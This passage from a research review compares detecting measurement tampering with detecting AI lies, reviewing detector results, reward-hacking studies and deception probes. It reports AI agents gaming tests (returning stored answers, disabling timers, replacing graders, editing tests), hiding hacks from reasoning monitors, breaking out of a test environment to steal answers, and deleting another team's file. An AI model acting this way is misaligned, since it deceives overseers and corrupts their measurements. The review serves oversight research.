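| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.57 |

These scores come from the best of many detectors, so a developer who had to choose one in advance could expect lower scores. Even for Mistral, the best single detector of this kind averaged only 0.85 across tasks. Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test questions did better, with the best averaging 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. No detector worked well across all models and tasks.

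Some of the low scores have ordinary explanations. Llama never properly learned to answer differently for Bob on the hemisphere, science and sentence tasks, so there was little for a detector to find. In the science data, the correct answer was almost always "true" for easy questions and "false" for hard ones, which made normal answers look unusual. But Llama learned Bob's rule for populations and sentiment, and detectors still did poorly on both.

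The most relevant result for tampering comes from questions that Alice and Bob answer identically, because only the cause differs there. On these questions, the best detector for Mistral scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 when the answers differed. For Llama, the scores were 0.81 and 0.77 respectively. The detectors could therefore still tell the two causes apart when the answers were identical, which is consistent with the center's argument. However, they may have responded to whatever the model uses to recognise Bob-like names rather than to Bob's rule itself.

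The failures do not count against the conjecture, because a list of the Bob-like names is an efficient discriminator for every one of these tasks. They show that standard methods can fail to find a difference even when it is very simple. Using more detectors of the same type would probably not help much. The scores of different activation-based detectors had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 across tasks and layers, so these detectors tended to miss the same things.

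A newer method relies on changes to the model's weights instead of its activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many slightly altered copies of a model and record how much each alteration changes the model's error on trusted inputs and on a new input. If the new input uses the same mechanism as the trusted ones, the errors should rise and fall together. If it uses a different mechanism, alterations that disturb one mechanism may not affect the other.

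The method consistently scored above 0.98 on language models with backdoors, including models built to hide the backdoor from detectors that read activations. On image models, it averaged 0.93 on a scale that rates defences against backdoors, while the next best method averaged 0.83. Keenan and colleagues explain that a backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, so it tends to depend on combinations of weights that normal predictions hardly use.

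Tampering may be harder to distinguish. A predictor could use much of the same knowledge about light, lenses and diamonds to forecast the output of a hacked camera and an intact one, so the two forecasts might respond to many of the same alterations. Keenan and colleagues tested mainly backdoors that researchers had planted, so their scores don't show how well the method would work on a predictor that had learned about tampering from ordinary data.

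## Does training remove the traces?

For most of the detectors described so far, researchers wrote or planted the tampering. An overseer of a real AI would have to learn from the tampering that arises in training, and training changes which kinds arise. If the AI is rewarded only when every reading is good, plans that leave conflicting readings go unrewarded and become less common. Roger and colleagues expect this to leave developers with many genuine successes, many cases of complete tampering, and very few conflicts from which a detector could learn.

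### When tampering starts to pay

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose honest plans end with all good readings a fraction $h$ of the time, and a tamperer fakes each of $k$ sensors independently with probability $p$. If a conflict earns nothing, tampering earns more than honest work when

$$p^k > h$$

With three sensors and $h = 0.6$, the tamperer has to succeed at each sensor more than 84% of the time. With ten sensors, the figure is 95%. A tamperer that succeeds less often earns less reward than an honest policy, so training pushes it back towards honest work. Extra independent sensors therefore help even if nobody looks for conflicts between them. But on a task that the AI can't do honestly, $h$ is close to zero, and training reinforces any tampering that works even occasionally.

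Once tampering pays, it becomes both more common and more skilful. The table follows a policy with three sensors to fake:

| Stage of training | Plans that tamper | Success at each sensor | Conflicts per 10,000 plans | Complete fakes per 10,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2% | 50% | 150 | 25 |
| Middle | 10% | 90% | 270 | 729 |
| Late | 40% | 99% | 119 | 3,881 |
| Very late | 60% | 99.9% | 18 | 5,982 |

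In the first row, tampering isn't yet worthwhile on tasks the AI can often do honestly, so its growth would have to begin on harder ones. The ratio shifts from six conflicts for every complete fake early on to more than 300 complete fakes for every conflict by the last row. At that point, a developer would have to run 1.7 million plans to get about 3,000 conflicts, as many as Redwood's vault data contains.

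Conflicts are most common in the middle of training, so a developer could save them as they appear and use them later. But they would show the methods the AI used while it was still clumsy, and it may have since switched to other methods.

### Making conflicts on purpose

One of Redwood's remedies for this shortage is to have people create examples of partial tampering by hand. Its researchers left such examples out of their trusted sets mostly for simplicity, so a developer could add them without changing the method.

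Training a detector on hand-made examples of tampering only helps if the predictor handles human tricks and the AI's tricks in a similar way. For example, a person might tape a photograph over the camera's lens, while the AI rewrites the camera's software. A detector trained on the person's examples may learn only to recognise photographs and miss the software change. Hand-made examples are least likely to resemble the hardest cases for overseers, in which the AI uses a trick that no person has thought of.

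The other remedy is to train a copy of the AI with a smaller penalty for conflicts and let it tamper in a safer environment. Suppose a conflict in the invented example earns 60% of the full reward. A tamperer that succeeds at each of three sensors only 60% of the time would now earn 0.65 on average, more than the 0.6 that honest plans earn. About 72% of its attempts would end in a conflict and 22% in a complete fake, providing a good supply of labelled examples.

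Here the developer assumes that the copy tampers in much the same way as the AI that people will use. The change in reward makes that less certain, because a model rewarded for fooling two sensors out of three has little reason to learn to fool the hardest one. The safer environment also has to resemble the real one closely enough for the same tricks to work in both.

Training the copy at all is risky. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. Developers would have to keep the copy well away from their products and use only its plans.

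### How coding agents cheat on tests

Coding agents regularly learn to pass their tests without doing the work. Their behavior is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the selection effect, and it also shows how overseers notice cheating.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, describes several cases involving OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the scorer checked both the program's answer and its running time. The scorer had already calculated the correct answer for comparison, so o3's program searched for that stored answer and returned it. The program also disabled the step that makes the clock wait for the chip to finish. Both measurements looked good as a result, so this was a small but real case of complete tampering.

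The fake was implausible, however, because it made the program seem to run almost infinitely fast. If the scorer had also used its own clock to time the program on an input whose answer the scorer hadn't yet calculated, it would have measured the real speed and found that it conflicted with the faked one.

In a different task, o3 replaced the grader with a function that always returned a perfect score. It had only one thing to corrupt, no matter how many problems the grader was supposed to mark, so adding problems would have made no difference.

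METR found such cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30% or more. On one of those tasks, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to exploit. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and the surrounding software was different. The harder tasks fit the condition above, since tampering is rewarded sooner when honest work rarely succeeds, but METR's comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

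METR noticed the cheating on RE-Bench by looking for implausibly high scores. When it found some in three groups of tasks, its staff read every run in those groups and discovered far more cheating, because many attempts had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. There was quite a lot of botched tampering in 2025, but it didn't leave conflicting readings that an automatic check could detect. Each run ended with a score, and a failed cheat with a poor score looks much like an honest attempt that went badly. The code and the agent's fairly open account of what it was doing revealed the tampering.

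HCAST scores are capped at 1, so METR couldn't find cheating there by searching for implausibly high scores. Instead, it had another model read the runs and report suspicious ones. METR then compared the two methods on an older model's RE-Bench runs. The methods found five cheats in total, with the score search catching three and the model reading the runs catching four. Both also raised many false alarms, so people had to review the flagged runs.

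Asking the agent to behave made little difference. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) reproduces METR's figures for one task, where o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions and 95% when instructed to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. METR ran each version 20 times, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The agent seemed to understand the problem. When METR asked o3 whether its plan to return the stored answer was what the user wanted, it said no all ten times.

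### Tests that no honest program can pass

METR's staff had to read the code to tell a clever solution from a cheat. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided that problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making the tests contradict the instructions. In one version, they changed the expected result of a single test. For example, if the instructions imply that $f(2)$ is 4, the altered test passes only if it is 5. In the other version, they kept the original test and added the altered one, so that $f(2)$ has to be both 4 and 5. They told the agents not to edit the tests and to follow the instructions when the tests contradicted them, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

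This amounts to a second measurement that the agent can't corrupt, since the researchers know before the run that a full set of good readings must be fake. They don't need to find a conflict between the tests.

On tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in large pieces of software, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one altered test. The newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but across all the models tested, more capable ones generally cheated more.

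The agents used four main tricks. For each one, the table lists a second measurement that should expose it and whether an innocent bug could cause the same disagreement between measurements. The last two columns are judgements based on how the tricks work, not experimental results.

| Trick | A second measurement | Could an innocent bug cause the same conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the tests | Run a clean copy of the same tests | No |
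| Make every comparison come out true | Compare plain values outside the program | Rarely |
| Count the calls and change the answer | Repeat the tests in another order | Sometimes |
| Recognise the test inputs | Use new inputs | Often |

The first row is the best case for Redwood's argument. The agent's copy of a test and a clean copy measure the same thing, so if one passes and the other fails, somebody has changed something. An agent that only recognises the test inputs will fail on new inputs and get no reward, but, as with the doubling function, the failure won't prove that it cheated, so the developer gains no labelled example of tampering. On the tasks with contradictory tests, more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models was editing the tests, whereas GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four tricks more than 14% of the time.

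Zhong and colleagues also tried several changes to the set-up. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored most of the honest performance. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, but it did not stop the other three tricks. When the agents could stop and flag a faulty task for a person, the cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with much less effect on Opus 4.1.

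Instructions mattered far more here than in METR's test. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any faulty test. On the larger software tasks, strict instructions lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%.

Feedback had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their average success on the original software tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their cheating on the contradictory ones rose from 33% to 38%. This shows how repeated attempts against the same measurements can lead an agent from honest failure to cheating, though it isn't the selection effect itself, because these agents weren't learning between tasks.

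### Lower rates in 2026

By late 2026, some agents cheated much less than others. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December. The tracker tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. InternetUA reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

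Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tampering with measurements. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space on a shared disk, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. The disk did have more free space afterwards, so the reading was correct and a second instrument would have confirmed it.

The readings can also be correct when agents steal the answers. InternetUA reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Correct stolen answers will pass hidden tests too, so overseers need a record of where the answers came from.

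The low rates are good news, but the models may have either stopped cheating or become better at judging when they can get away with it. The 2026 Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* describes experiments showing that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends partly on what it believes about oversight and the grader's ability. It also depends on whether partial success earns points, which matters for Redwood's second remedy because that remedy produces conflicts by rewarding partial success.

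Models also often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one evaluation. METR warned in 2025 that if blatant cheating disappeared, evaluators would have to look more carefully to make sure that the problem had been fixed.

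### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading that text has been one of the best ways to catch them cheating. Training can make cheating harder to see there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

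*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often words associated with hacking appeared. Over the same period, features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

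If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, the figures work out as follows:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, but someone who counted only the hacks the model admitted to would have seen a drop of about 10%. A search for suspicious words would have shown a 61% drop, and anyone relying on it might have concluded that the penalty was working.

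This is one pair of small runs, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models. The general result is unsurprising, though. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) had already tested adding a monitor of agents' written reasoning to the training reward. A little training against the monitor made the agents more capable and better behaved. With more training, they learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions, as Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) summarises the finding in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Mowshowitz's rule is that developers should train on a model's final output and never on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour.

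The accident doesn't show that sensor conflicts would disappear as easily. A model can easily leave a sentence out of its reasoning and still take the same shortcut. A tamperer that has faked the camera's reading but not the pressure plate's can't remove the conflict by not mentioning it. It has to fake the plate's reading too, or leave both sensors alone, and faking both may be difficult. The condition $p^k > h$ describes this difficulty, which depends on how independent the sensors are. If all the readings pass through one computer, removing the conflict may be nearly as easy as leaving out a sentence.

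Sensor conflicts are also facts about the world, and a developer can make them harder to avoid by adding instruments, but can't add a second stream of written reasoning that the model doesn't write. Training against conflicts would still produce a pattern similar to Google's if tampering still earned reward. Visible failures would become rarer and complete fakes more common, so a developer couldn't tell from a falling number of conflicts whether tampering was going up or down.

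The second trace, the unusual cause of a good forecast, lies inside the predictor. If the predictor is a separate model, the policy's reward doesn't directly change it, but the policy can still drift towards plans that the predictor processes normally. Roger and colleagues suggest building the predictor from the policy. This would give the predictor the same knowledge as the policy but expose more of its internals to the policy's training. Optimisation can also defeat detectors that read a model's internals.

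### Auditing and rewarding

A developer can use a detector without training the AI on its output. The developer might use it to check a sample of finished work, block suspicious results before anyone relies on them, or decide whether a model is fit for release. There is then less reason to expect the traces to disappear, though a developer who keeps retraining a model until it passes also creates some pressure to remove them.

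The evidence for this use is fairly encouraging. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI found that a model reading an agent's reasoning could be far better at catching cheating than one given only the agent's actions and outputs, even though the monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the agent. METR tried something similar from outside OpenAI, which ran METR's classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3 and returned the 15 most suspicious along with 10 chosen at random. METR's reviewers confirmed that the classifier had found reasoning about cheating.

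Monitors catch fewer cheats on complicated work. Zhong and colleagues found that language models caught 86–89% of cheats on short puzzles but only 42–65% on larger software tasks. The agents had not been trained against the monitors, so these figures better indicate how many cheats monitors would catch in an audit than how many they would catch if used as a training reward.

Filtering the training data falls somewhere in between. Roger and colleagues think it may be enough to discard a fixed share of plans, the most suspicious ones, and train the policy on the rest. But the AI then learns from the plans that got past the detector. Suppose a detector catches 99% of fakes made in one way and 10% of fakes made in another, and only one fake in a hundred is of the second kind, so it catches 98% overall. If the mix of fakes after each round of training matches the mix that got through, the detector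 catches 57% after one round and 11% after two, even though it recognises each kind as well as it did before.

Real training changes the AI in smaller steps, and fakes also compete with honest plans for reward. If the detector catches most fakes of every kind, tampering may get so little reward that training eliminates it before the AI finds a weakness in the detector. Roger and colleagues are willing to accept some tampering during training, provided that the detectors learn from it and eventually eliminate it. This requires some way to find the fakes the detector missed, such as an occasional expensive investigation of plans that looked clean.

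When a monitor finds a cheat, METR suggests repairing the scoring program instead of punishing the agent. An agent can avoid a penalty by hiding its cheat, but it gains nothing by hiding an exploit that no longer works. Exploits the monitor misses still earn reward, so repairs reduce the pressure to hide but don't remove it. In the vault, this would mean responding to a hacked camera by moving its software out of the AI's reach.

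The evidence on how rewards affect detectors based on sensor agreement is still mostly indirect. Redwood's 2023 experiments gave the AI no incentive to avoid the detector, and the results on written reasoning concern a trace that is much easier to remove. Roger and colleagues proposed training a policy by trial and error where it has an incentive to tamper, then measuring whether their detectors could stop the tampering while still letting it learn the job.

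## Does deception in general lack this structure?

Redwood's claim is a comparison, and the evidence so far concerns only one side of it. Tampering could leave traces and still be no easier to detect than lying, if lies leave traces of the same kind. The table sets the vault beside the hardest case for a lie detector, a single false statement that nobody can check:

| | Vault with a camera and a pressure plate | A lone false statement |
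|---|---|---|
| What agrees when all is well | The two readings | There is nothing to compare |
| What a botched attempt leaves | A conflict that a program can label | Possibly nothing |
| What normally causes the signal | The diamond | The speaker's beliefs, goals and instructions |

Most lies fall somewhere between these two columns. An AI that lies about a bank balance makes a claim that the bank can contradict.

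### Weak supervisors and strong models

In December 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger of Redwood compared tampering detection with a broad problem called weak-to-strong generalisation. A developer trains a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor and hopes that the model will become more accurate than the labels. They were responding to new work from OpenAI, later published as Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which a small language model plays the part of the human supervisor. The paper's measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

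$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovery on language tasks was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when training also reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. But when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

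In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, Greenblatt and Roger argue that tampering is the easier case. The overseers' measurements are sufficient unless someone tampers with them, so overseers don't have to worry about innocent mistakes. Tampering also has the two traces, and Greenblatt and Roger know of no particular reason for these to disappear in a model that represents the measurements prominently. By contrast, a method that relies on confidence or consistency fails if "what humans think" is more prominent in the model than what is true, which they consider very likely for models trained on human text. They conclude that a reliable method is substantially more likely to exist for tampering than for the general problem, although solving the general problem would be more valuable.

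They admit that they still have no precise definition of tampering, but a commenter suggested that language models could judge it. The commenter argued that whether a score rose for a valid reason is a value judgement, and that models understand people well enough to make such judgements moderately well and explain them so that people can confirm them. Someone who replied in the same discussion agreed that powerful models will probably know when they are tampering and that asking them may work for quite a while, but was less hopeful about work that people don't understand at all, such as proteins designed by a model trained through trial and error.

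Relying on a model to judge whether tampering occurred also gives up part of the advantage, because overseers then need that model to be honest, which brings back the general problem of detecting deception.

Another commenter pointed out that there is no sharp line between manipulating a user and pleasing one, whereas seizing the reward system is a distinct kind of act. Tampering with a human rater may therefore be more like ordinary deception than like hacking a camera.

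Later results on the general problem are mixed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that the simple method often left the strong model performing worse than its supervisors when test data differed from training data. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better methods and raised the share of the gap recovered from 0.23 to 0.97 on a chat task. Their best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but brought no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. These results show that general methods can work very well on some data, but they don't resolve Greenblatt and Roger's doubt about whether any of them works reliably.

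### Lies have to fit the facts too

The main objection to Redwood's comparison is that a liar also has several things to fake. An AI that falsely says the diamond is safe must also say that the robber left with nothing and that the pedestal isn't empty, or its answers will contradict each other. Honest answers agree because they all draw on what the model believes about the vault, so false answers need something else to make them match. Both of Redwood's traces therefore seem to have counterparts in lying.

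In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built models that show how this can happen. They trained some models to believe that the user was female (or male) and to deny knowing it. When asked directly, one such model answers that it has no information about the user's gender. But when asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it has to use either *allé* or *allée*, and it uses the feminine form. The translation works like a second sensor. On unfamiliar questions where gender mattered, models built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the hidden belief in 78% of cases.

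This parallel is real but weaker than it looks. One speaker produces all the answers, just as one computer may hold the footage from a hundred cameras. A model can also reread its earlier answers before giving the next one, so keeping its story consistent may take very little effort.

Contradictions are also poor labels for lies. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the instructions changed what the model believed about itself. If so, a model that calls itself Gemini in one conversation and Qwen in another has contradicted itself without lying. Even when one of two contradictory statements is a lie, the contradiction doesn't show which. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents instead of chatbots, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. Recording the actions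 adds a measurement to compare with the words.

Finally, some deception involves no false statement. When a model secretly withholds a solution, for example, there is no statement that another answer could contradict.

### Searching for a feature that obeys logic

Researchers have tried to use the consistency of true statements directly. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks inside a model for a feature that behaves like truth. The method needs no labels because it relies on the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

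The method turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both, and the method subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from one and of all the "No" texts from the other, so that the final word itself gives less away. A probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training adjusts the probe to reduce

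$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. Without the second term, the probe could output 0.5 for every text without any loss. With both terms, outputting 0.5 for both texts gives a loss of 0.25, outputting 0.95 and 0.05 gives 0.0025, and giving both texts a 0.9 probability of being true gives 1.45.

Across five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When Burns and Ye's team misled one model by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy stayed above 80%.

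However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the rule doesn't single out truth. A probe could instead track any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. It would give the "Yes" text a 1 if the property holds and a 0 if it doesn't, and give the "No" text the opposite. The two numbers would always add up to 1 and one of them would always be 0, so the loss would be zero.

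Ten unrelated yes-no questions have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets of answers, and every set obeys the rule. Asking about combinations, such as "Are x and y both true?", doesn't reduce the number, because each set determines consistent answers to those questions too. The residual check in control theory likewise misses any corruption that matches a state the system could really be in.

In practice, the probes found whatever feature was most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many of them instead identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. A simpler method without the consistency rule gave similar predictions, so the rule probably contributed little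 even when the method succeeded.

It is logically possible for a camera to show a diamond while the plate registers an empty pedestal, so when the two agree in case after case, something in the world has to explain it. A statement and its negation, however, have opposite truth values in every possible world, so finding a feature that fits this pattern gives no information about which world is the real one.

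### What a person would believe

The most dangerous alternative to the truth is what a human would conclude, which is the answer the human-imitating reporter gives. Someone watching faked footage believes that the diamond is there, that the robber failed and that nobody needs to call the police. These beliefs are consistent because they describe a situation that could have been real, so asking more questions will produce more answers that fit the same false picture.

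*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a real example of consistent error. When people guessed bloggers' genders, their labels never broke the one logical rule checked in the paper, but they were right only 60% of the time on the test set.

An opposing argument, from *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), is that a search for coherent answers starts from everything a model learned in pretraining, so a conspiracy theory would score badly because it contradicts so much else. This is plausible for falsehoods that most writers reject. The search would offer less protection against a mistake that nearly any observer would make, because that mistake would fit the human-written training data well.

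Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods, including a probe trained on correct labels for easy facts. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were accurate, most methods picked out political leaning instead. No method was reliable across the tests, and combining several helped only partly. The probe's labelled facts are the nearest equivalent of Redwood's trusted set, and the probe was still unreliable, so having easy cases with known answers isn't enough by itself.

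### Lie detectors in 2025 and 2026

Detectors trained on examples of lying often do well on similar examples. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) described an early detector that asked a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie and looked for a pattern in the answers. It worked on new topics and on models it hadn't been trained on. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reported that probes detected deceptive arguments with more than 90% accuracy, but performed at chance on the smallest models.

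Boxo and colleagues also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions in the activations that carried information about deception. A signal spread across that many directions might be hard to hide, or many of the directions might reflect style and subject matter that happened to accompany the deceptive arguments.

The best-known result is from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), which reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

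Deception probes transfer unevenly to new kinds of lies. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets. It scored AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about concealing an insider trade, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes trained directly on the new datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, using only 100 directions taken from the role-play data. Those directions therefore contained the information needed to detect the new kinds of deception, but training on role-play had weighted the wrong ones.

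The results in *Rift* (2026) are more encouraging. Its probes averaged 0.873 when transferred between role-played lies and a bluffing game within one model family. Transfer between families was more fragile once the honest prompts were padded to the same length as the lying ones.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the wrong features that probes had learned. They had models answer questions as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and 13 other characters with false beliefs, and counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. In the table's first column of scores, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character. In the second, both true and false answers follow the character's prompt. In the third, the correct answer to a simple question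 breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong one obeys it.

| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Role-played reasons to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Paired honest and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
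| Simple facts plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

These are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Scores near zero in the last column mean that a probe treated obedience as honesty. The last row is the new probe by von Klinski and colleagues, who designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, but its results on the characters suggest that better training data can fix a good part of the problem. The researchers expect other misleading features to remain.

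Most detectors also do much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, made 13 models that mention hidden beliefs or habits in their written reasoning but deny them in their answers. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
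|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe after "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars. The comparison favours the judge, because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. They report a similar result from *Liars' Bench* (2025), Kretschmar and colleagues' collection of prompted and trained lies, on which earlier detectors scored near chance in many settings.

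### Whether lies have anything in common

Some detector failures may come from bad labels. In one widely used honesty test, the model is told to play a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own posture and steady voice in its answer, so Smith and colleagues suspected that it was writing fiction. A detector that classifies this answer as honest may therefore be right, even if the answer is labeled deceptive.

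Cooney and colleagues checked models' beliefs more carefully, but they describe a circular problem. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already be able to detect the lie in some other way. Any well-labelled test therefore includes only lies that leave evidence somewhere.

Lies may also share no internal mechanism. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may have no internal feature for that tactic, because each instance can arise separately from its search through possible moves. Strategic deception might likewise be a pattern in a model's behaviour with no common cause inside the model. Today's models generally have to write out a complicated deceptive plan before they can carry it out, which gives them one shared step, but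 future models may not need to.

Redwood's argument about causes relies on a weaker assumption, which is that good readings have a familiar mechanism in honest cases. The fakes can differ from one another in any way. An honesty detector could work the same way, by learning how a model produces answers it believes and flagging everything else. It is unknown whether honest answers on very different subjects share enough of a mechanism for this to work.

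### Why the scores cannot be compared

It would be easy to set the vault detectors' scores, the best of them above 0.98, beside the 0.75 for trained liars and conclude that tampering is easier to detect. The numbers don't support that, because almost everything differs between the two experiments:

- **The label.** The vault's labels are certain, while researchers have to infer which statements are lies.
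- **The training data.** Redwood's probes learned from conflicts produced by the same templates as the fakes. The lie detectors had to recognise a kind of lying absent from their training.
- **The model.** Redwood's detectors read small predictors that forecast someone else's code. The lie detectors read much larger models that were producing the lies themselves.
- **The measure.** The linear probe's AUROC of 0.75 on trained liars goes with a balanced accuracy of 0.52. A detector that caught 5% of lies with 1% false alarms would also have a balanced accuracy of 0.52, so a badly placed threshold can hide a useful ranking.

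### An experiment that could compare them

A fair test would use one model and one hidden fact, and change only the measurements. The design proposed below combines parts of the existing experiments.

A language model runs a simulated vault and then tells the owner whether the diamond is safe. The simulator keeps a log that the model can't reach, so researchers can always check where the diamond is. Training rewards good readings and a reassuring report, which should produce some episodes where the diamond is gone but the readings and report indicate that it is safe. Researchers keep an episode only if a copy of the model, shown the same events and given no reason to lie, correctly says where the diamond is. Each kept episode where the diamond is gone but appears safe then involves tampering and very probably also a lie.

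Researchers next train detectors on the same episodes but give each detector different information:

| What the overseers can use | What the condition tests |
|---|---|
| The final report alone | Lying without redundancy |
| The report and one reading copied three times | More data without independence |
| The report and three independent readings | Redwood's structure |
| The report and answers to three related questions | Consistency among statements |

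Each detector gets the same trusted set and the same number of untrusted episodes, and reads a copy of the same model, which has learned to predict whatever the overseers can use. Each is then tested on the same equal mix of real and fake positives, and in all of these the report, the readings and the answers are good. The prompts must be identical for real and fake positives, because von Klinski and colleagues showed how easily a probe learns the prompt instead of what it is meant to detect. A detector that only tracks what a person would believe will score 0.5, since a person would believe the diamond was safe every time.

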